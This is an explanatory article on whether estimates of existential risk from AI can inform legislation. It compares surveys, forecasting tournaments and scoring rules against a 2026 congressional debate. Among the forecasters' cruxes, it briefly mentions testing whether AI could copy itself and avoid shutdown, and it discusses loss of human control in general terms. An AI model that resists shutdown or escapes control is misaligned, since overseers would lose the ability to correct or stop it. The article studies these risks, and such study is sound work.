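# Can existential risk from AI be quantified well enough to legislate against it?

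## What is being estimated, and why lawmakers are asking

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers, executives and forecasters have been estimating its probability for years. One person's estimate is informally called their p(doom), and published values run from zero to 99.99%, the figure Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These numbers interested mainly the people who produced them until September 2026, when they became a matter for the United States Congress.

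On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put his own probability that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. But he added, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arising from systems that improve themselves.

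According to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called within days for urgent action, with proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a pause on advanced AI. Solender saw little urgency among the leaders of either chamber, although The Indian Express reported that Senate majority leader John Thune was already drafting a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But a senior committee Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility.

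When reporters asked President Trump on September 10 whether he had any concerns about AI causing extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any" (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). Three days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" (Cyprus Mail, *‘Very negative forces’ raising concerns over AI, says Trump*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, invited colleagues to a private briefing, scheduled for September 16, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, three prominent voices on AI risk (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). By December 2 he was calling AI a national emergency on the Senate floor and writing that its creators see "a significant chance of eliminating our species" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).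 He granted that his critics might be right that AI will develop safely, but preferred to take precautions (IBTimes UK, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*).

It is hard to find anyone in this exchange whose position would have changed if Hubinger had written 5% or 20%, and Sanders omits the figure from his version. So it helps to know what the figure was estimating before asking whether anyone can estimate the risk well enough to legislate.

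### Which outcome, by when, and under what policy

"Doom" has no settled meaning. Axios notes that some people use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Press accounts still present estimates side by side as if they were for the same outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hinton's 10–20% chance of human extinction next to the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly". Because these outcomes differ, the two figures can't be averaged or used to conclude that Amodei is more worried than Hinton.

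Four outcomes need separate names. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented person's answers, to show how widely they can differ without contradicting one another.

| Outcome | What counts | Invented person's probability that AI causes it by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded disaster | Severe harm far short of global catastrophe, such as tens to thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage | 90% |
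| Global catastrophe | An event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years | 5% |
| Extinction | No human being survives | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as lasting disempowerment | 8% |

The threshold for a global catastrophe, 10% of the people now alive, is more than 800 million deaths. That is very high: the Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, and a pandemic that killed twenty million people would fall between the table's first two rows. The rows also don't run in a simple order of severity. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so the probability of existential catastrophe can never be lower than that of extinction. But lasting disempowerment, another kind, might kill nobody. The invented person gives 8% to existential catastrophe and only 1% to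 extinction because they think humans are much more likely to lose control for good and live on than to all die. A global catastrophe from which the survivors rebuild is not existential.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but he thinks AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are well worth debating. He also complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the week of Coxon's post, expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. In a statement quoted by Axios, he says only that most people "could die" if that happens.

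In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, co-host of *AI in the AM*. Narayanan gave a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050, but said his p(doom) for the same year was "literally zero". Anyone who counts the end of biological humans as extinction would put his p(doom) at 5%, even if they agreed with him about the future and differed only on what "doom" means.

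The deadline matters as much as the outcome. Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction "right now", because the worst that current models could do is hack into something and damage infrastructure (the interview is in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). This is compatible with his fear for 2030. Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, to 2036. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed this to a 10% chance "this decade", although the article itself gives the longer period.

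Changing the deadline of an estimate can change the probability a great deal. If the danger were the same every year and came to 10% over ten years, the chance would be a little over 4% by the end of 2030 and about 54% by the end of 2100. The danger is surely not the same every year, since Hubinger attaches nearly all of it to superintelligence, which does not yet exist. That makes the conversion harder, because the reader also needs to know when he expects superintelligence to arrive.

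Estimates also depend on a third assumption, usually unstated, about what governments and companies will do in the meantime. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, cited a survey figure of about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The phrase "if we keep building it" is a condition, and most quoted estimates have none. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that governments impose strict rules, and put the risk at 2% with the rules and 17% without them. Her overall p(doom) would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17%, or 5%. A legislator who hears "5%" and concludes that rules are unnecessary has misread her estimate, which is low only because she expects governments to impose them.

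Forecasters can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody tried to deflect it, then estimate how much deflection would help. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that AI has no such baseline. AI doesn't exist without human activity, and companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster can still give one probability for each of two specified policies, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But few public estimates come in that form.

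### Frequency, model and degree of confidence

Even when the outcome, deadline and policy are fixed, "10%" can mean three different things. One is a frequency. When an insurer gives a driver a 10% chance of an accident, it means that about one in ten similar drivers had one in the past. Past frequencies for AI come mainly from current technology, not the systems that people fear, so they are a poor guide to extinction risk. For example, titotal remarks in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trendline through deaths from AI so far would probably yield a very low probability of extinction.

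A probability can also be the output of a model. In a Sherlock Holmes story that *AI as Normal Technology* retells, Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can calculate this by counting because he has worked out that the man is searching, in a predictable way, for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used a model to compute a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but the conditional probabilities he started from were themselves uncertain across orders of magnitude.

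The third meaning is subjective probability, which is how strongly a person believes something on a scale from 0 to 1. Hubinger's "I personally think" shows that his figure is one of these. Hinton, whose own estimate is also of this kind, told CNN in remarks quoted by Axios that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

In the Holmes story, the jewel is already in one particular bust, and Holmes could find it by breaking them open, so the probability reflects only what he does not know. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty about a die roll is aleatoric, because even someone who knows everything about how the die was made can do no better than one in six. Whether a superintelligence built by a given method would stay under human control looks more like the question of where the jewel is. There may well be a definite answer that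 nobody has yet, and one discovery could move a careful person's estimate from 10% to nearly 0% or nearly 100%.

Much of the alarm in September came from people hearing a personal judgement as a measured failure rate. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. An aircraft maker bases its failure rates on flight records and tested components. Hubinger has expertise and early access to unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to him but does not turn his figure into a failure rate. The figure is still worrying, because it means he is no more than 90% confident that AI will not kill everyone.

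### The challenge from Narayanan and Kapoor

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates should not guide policy at all. They published the argument in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, because p(doom) was driving policy attention "to an unprecedented degree". They wrote that the estimates had not become more rigorous since 2024.

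Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must give reasons when it restricts people's freedom, so if the reason is a probability, the forecaster must be able to justify it. They know of basically three ways to do that. The first is to point to past cases, as insurers do, but they argue that no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to derive the number from a theory, but they argue that nobody has a theory of technological progress and governance that would support one. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgment. A skeptic might accept this from someone with an excellent record of forecasts, but they argue that no record on ordinary events can establish skill at forecasting an event so rare and so unlike the rest.

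Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than critics sometimes assume. They think it is generally good to quantify forecasts, and Narayanan advises an expert forecasting panel on AI. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. They accept existential-risk forecasting as an academic activity and grant that it may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their objection is empirical, so better evidence could in principle resolve it, though they do not expect that to happen soon.

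Another commenter on the AI as Normal Technology essay identified its weakest point by asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk. The objection undermines their policy advice but not their case against the estimates. They answer in part that the burden of proof is unequal, because anyone who wants to restrict freedom based on a high estimate has to defend that estimate. People who think inaction is the larger danger will not accept this, and no probability can settle who has the burden of proof.

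### Well enough for what

Policymakers can use a risk estimate in several ways, and some require a much more accurate estimate than others. Getting a subject onto the agenda requires the least accuracy. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent investigation and precautionary measures if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop technology that we cannot be confident humanity would survive. This is a low bar, because the 1% is the chance of developing such technology, not of extinction. For getting the subject onto the agenda, it hardly matters whether Hubinger's figure should be 2% or 50%.

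Even when a number is meant only as a signal, people can read it differently. Lina Khan, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%, before using that label. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They suggest that if the aim is only to get attention, it would be more honest to say plainly that the risk is serious.

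To rank AI against pandemics when dividing a budget, a legislature needs estimates of both risks that cover the same outcome by the same date, with errors smaller than the gap between them. If the estimates are 1% for AI and 0.3% for pandemics, but the AI estimate is ten times too high, the AI risk is really 0.1% and the ranking is wrong.

To justify a costly restriction, lawmakers need to know the size of the risk and how far the restriction would lower it. They also need reasons they can give to the people who will bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limits on open models, which developers release for anyone to use and adapt. A company that loses its business to such a limit can contest a model's assumptions or a set of past cases, but it has very little basis for contesting another person's degree of confidence.

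The most demanding use of a risk estimate is to enforce a numerical limit. A statute might forbid the release of any system whose chance of causing a global catastrophe exceeds one in a million per year. Because the number would decide individual cases, two competent inspectors would have to reach nearly the same figure for the same system, and a court would need a way to tell which one was wrong if they did not. Hubinger's estimate could not be used this way, and he never offered it for this use.

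## What surveys and forecasting tournaments report

Hubinger, like nearly everyone who volunteers a p(doom), chose his own outcome and deadline. To get comparable figures, researchers ask many people the same question and usually publish the median, or middle answer. Their studies differ in who answers, whether respondents can earn money for accuracy, and whether they debate each other before settling on a number.

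### Argument without agreement

The most elaborate of these studies is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, usually on world events. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar dangers. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts in discussion with a team and wrote out their reasons. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or to cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also estimated the likelihood of a global catastrophe by the same dates.

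The institute could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts against outcomes, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring: each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the closest predictions earned the best scores. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people who scored well gave lower risk estimates. Better forecasters may worry less, but the superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a fairly small circle who often discuss forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers.

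The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. For extinction by 2030, they were 0.02% and 0.0001%. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, compared with 88 superforecasters. Individual answers varied widely. By one reader's calculation from the published answers, the middle 90% of experts and superforecasters ranged from less than 0.0001% to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

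The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active, although the institute offered bonuses for persuasive reasoning. In the teams' written arguments, some participants doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Others doubted that it could kill everyone, since millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Their opponents argued that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether humans would hand critical systems over to AI because it would be so efficient, or keep AI away from them because handing them over would look too risky.

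Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could fully replace human labor cheaply, or transform the world just as profoundly. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some of them think the world is more dangerous than others do.

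Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. In comments under the institute's announcement, one wrote that slow exchanges in written threads rarely change anyone's mind on a complicated subject. Another described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and said they often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

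In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, this time with video calls and much more time. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and by members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on existential risk. Nine of the eleven "skeptics" were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the results.

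At the start of this study, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The study's abstract gives the closing medians, while anyone who cites 25% and 0.1% is using the opening ones. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

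The study also used an unusually narrow definition of existential catastrophe. Apart from extinction, it counted only a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The definition would not cover a rich and populous world run by AI systems in which humans had permanently lost all say, an outcome that many people who worry about AI have in mind.

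The institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the groups, a little over one percentage point out of nearly 23. The groups mostly wanted different evidence. Skeptics would respond to demonstrations of lethal technology or of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research.

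The skeptics and the concerned group largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The skeptics' median probability that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. They disagreed about what happens next. Skeptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. When the institute asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

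The two groups nearly agreed when asked about a thousand-year period and a longer list of bad outcomes, which added misaligned AI halving the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group's median probability for at least one outcome on the list was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The label "skeptic" is slightly misleading, because this group thinks AI may well end badly but expects that to take centuries.

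### Rapid progress and smaller disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from May 19 to June 10, 2026, in which respondents estimated the risk under different assumptions about AI progress. This approach helps if the dispute is mostly about what AI will be able to do and when. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It gave them two scenarios. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 equals or beats the best people at both mental and physical work.

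Assuming slow progress, the median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Each of these estimates assumes that one of the two scenarios comes about, so none is an overall forecast. Someone who accepted the panel's medians and gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%, just over a third of the 10% median for rapid progress.

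At least some of the low estimates also depend on governments acting, a condition that matters more to a legislature. Some panelists wrote that they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

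Estimates for smaller disasters are much higher. The institute asked for the probability that a single AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, so they don't simply give low probabilities to anything alarming about AI. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

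Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher probabilities of "catastrophic" harm, over only five years. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 specialists in AI risk they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the answers.

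The experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organizations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking. These probabilities can't be added to give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because a single event could count under several of the risks.

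Different definitions of catastrophe explain most of the apparent conflict between the 21.5% and the estimate from the institute's panel, whose median for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 was 1% even under rapid progress. In the Delphi study, a harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about an eight-hundredth of the minimum toll for a global catastrophe, and the financial threshold requires no deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

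A better comparison is with the institute's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion. Its experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62% probability of the event gives about 15%. Multiplying medians is crude, but the result is fairly close to the Delphi experts' 21.5%. The Delphi experts still look more worried, since their figure was for only one of 24 risks and their threshold was a million deaths rather than 50.

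The Delphi study is also one of the few that asked for the same probability under two policies. The experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% when they assumed that organizations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Lawmakers would want an estimate like this for a specific bill, but the study didn't assess one. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of these efforts short and concede that different experts may have imagined different measures.

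### One question for researchers, safety leaders and language models

The figure the press reports most often comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main question is how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording is close to the usual meaning of existential catastrophe. The question has no deadline, and respondents do not discuss their answers or earn anything for accuracy.

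AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, later asked language models the survey's question about existential risk from AI and gives the researchers' answers for comparison. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered this wording of the question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority of very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

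AI Impacts collected its next survey responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, while Congress was arguing about Coxon. The median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press. AI Impacts had written to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts was left with 1,580 people after removing those it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

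The median's doubling in about a year may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when few answers change. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have dropped below 10%. The mean, which depends on every answer, rose by only about two percentage points between the surveys.

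The spread of answers is more informative than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, which means a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That is a little strong, since three quarters of these researchers gave a probability of at least 1% to an outcome that would be about the worst in history. But reporting that "AI researchers think there is a 10% chance" implies an agreement that doesn't exist, and adding "of extinction" misstates the outcome, because the question also includes disempowerment.

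People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. People who attend such a summit already think, almost by definition, that the risk deserves their time.

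Their comments show that they did not all interpret the question the same way. One put extinction alone below 10%, with disempowerment making up most of a higher total. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's existed. Still, the wording can hardly explain the whole difference from the AI Impacts researchers. The researchers' question had no deadline, so it also covered catastrophes after 2100. Anyone who answered both questions and read "disempowerment" the same way in each should have given the researchers' question at least as high a probability. Yet the researchers' median was 15 points lower.

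In November 2026 Kauk put the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each one five times at every reasoning setting. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. A typical model's estimate rose with price, which tends to track capability, from 7.0% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end.

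Treating this as 241 further opinions would be a mistake. A large group of forecasters is useful when its members make different errors, because the errors then partly cancel out. Language models learn from much the same text, which includes earlier surveys of AI researchers. In 18% of the explanations Kauk collected, the model referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. He concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect an average of what humans have written, adjusted by the developers' training. Citing the models' 10% as confirmation of the researchers' 10% may therefore count some of the same opinions twice.

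### How much comes from the question and how much from the people

The table gives the main results. The Delphi figure is a mean, and the range beside it is a 95% confidence interval for that mean, so the range is much narrower than the spread of individual experts' answers.

| Population | Outcome | Horizon | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | Middle 90% of experts and superforecasters together, without zeros: under 0.0001% to 37% |
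| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Same | 2100 | 0.38% | As above |
| Concerned participants, 2023 follow-up | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 25% at the start, 20% at the end | — |
| Skeptics, 2023 follow-up | Same | 2100 | 0.10% at the start, 0.12% at the end | — |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) | — |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Same | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | — |
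| Expert panel, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | — |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Same | None | 10% | Middle half: 1% to 25% |
| AI risk specialists, Delphi study, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | 16.9% to 26.4% (interval for the mean) |
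| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | Middle half: 14% to 50% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |

No study put every question to every group, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributes to the variation. In several studies, though, the same people answered more than one question, and their answers varied widely. The tournament's AI experts rated a global catastrophe four times as likely as extinction by the same date, and extinction 150 times as likely by 2100 as by 2030. The estimate from skeptics in the follow-up rose from 0.12% to 30% when the institute extended the period to a thousand years and lengthened the list of outcomes. The answer format can also affect estimates. Members of the public gave far lower risks when they answered in odds instead of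 percentages.

On the same question, the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of about eight, but changing the deadline shifted each group's estimate by much more. The factor of more than 160 between the concerned participants and the skeptics is weak evidence of how far apart experts usually are, because the institute selected those people for their disagreement. Most of the gap between the highest and lowest medians in the table therefore comes from differences in the questions. A reader who sees 62% in one headline and 0.08% in another is probably looking at estimates for two different outcomes, in this case from the same panel.

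Within any one group, differences between people account for much more of the variation. The AI researchers were all asked the same question in 2023, and their answers ranged from 0% to 70% even without the most extreme tenth. More discussion has not reduced such differences much, and accuracy so far does not show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's questions with answers by mid-2025. If a congressional committee picked two of the December 2024 respondents at random as witnesses, there would be roughly a one-in-eight chance that one would put the risk at 1% or less and the other at 25% or more.

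## Whether a forecaster's accuracy on this question can be tested

A committee facing two such witnesses might reasonably ask which has been right more often. Weather services and forecasting websites answer that kind of question with a formula that gives each forecast a penalty once people know what happened. The forecaster with the lower average penalty over many forecasts has the better record.

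### Two ways to score a forecast

Let p be the probability that a forecaster gave, and let x be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two most common formulas are:

Brier penalty = (p − x)²

Logarithmic penalty = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Suppose Ruth gives an event a 10% chance and Tom gives it 1%.

| Penalty | Ruth (10%) | Tom (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.81 | 0.98 |
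| Brier, event does not happen | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Logarithmic, event does not happen | 0.105 | 0.010 |

Suppose Tom forecasts 1% and Ruth forecasts 10%. If the true chance is 10%, Tom will score better than Ruth nine times out of ten, because the event usually doesn't happen. But his penalty when it does happen is so large that his average penalty is higher than hers, at 0.098 against 0.090 on the Brier formula and 0.47 against 0.33 on the logarithmic one. Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proves this by showing that the expected score is best exactly when the forecast equals the true probability.

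The Brier and logarithmic penalties treat rare events differently. The Brier penalty depends on the absolute distance between forecast and truth, and all very small probabilities are close together. If the true chance is one in a thousand, someone who calls the event impossible has a lower expected Brier penalty than someone who says 0.3%. *The problem with the Brier score* treats this as a defect, since most people would rather have a forecaster who is off by a factor of three than one who rules out something that can happen. The logarithmic penalty for ruling out an event that then happens is infinite. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends the logarithmic penalty to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones, as people comparing estimates of extinction risk do.

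Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this harsh penalty inflates estimates. They argue in AI as Normal Technology that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind will rationally report its higher end. This overstates the effect, because the best report under a proper scoring rule is the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 10% should say about 5%. Many people would expect a lower number from someone who thinks the risk may well be negligible, but 5% is the probability that follows from her beliefs, so the penalty hasn't inflated it.

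### What the 2022 tournament's record shows

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. These covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Participants stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress on four questions. These covered AI results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

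| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the olympiad result gives the superforecasters a logarithmic penalty of 3.8 and the experts 2.5. The experts' better score does not show that their higher figure for extinction deserves more trust. Experts on both AI and climate expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and on the climate questions this made them less accurate. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes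 that year, against medians of 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

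These rules are useless for predicting extinction. A rule that predicts no change would forecast survival every year and be wrong only in the year extinction happened. A forecaster is worth consulting about an unprecedented event only if they can foresee a break in the pattern. The AI questions involved something like a break, and most participants did not foresee it.

The institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. This is weak evidence in either direction, because only four of the results above are about AI, and they are close to being one result, since all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. Superforecasters who were wrong about the pace of AI have some reason to raise their extinction estimates,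 but the two groups disagreed mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives, which no question resolved by 2025 could test.

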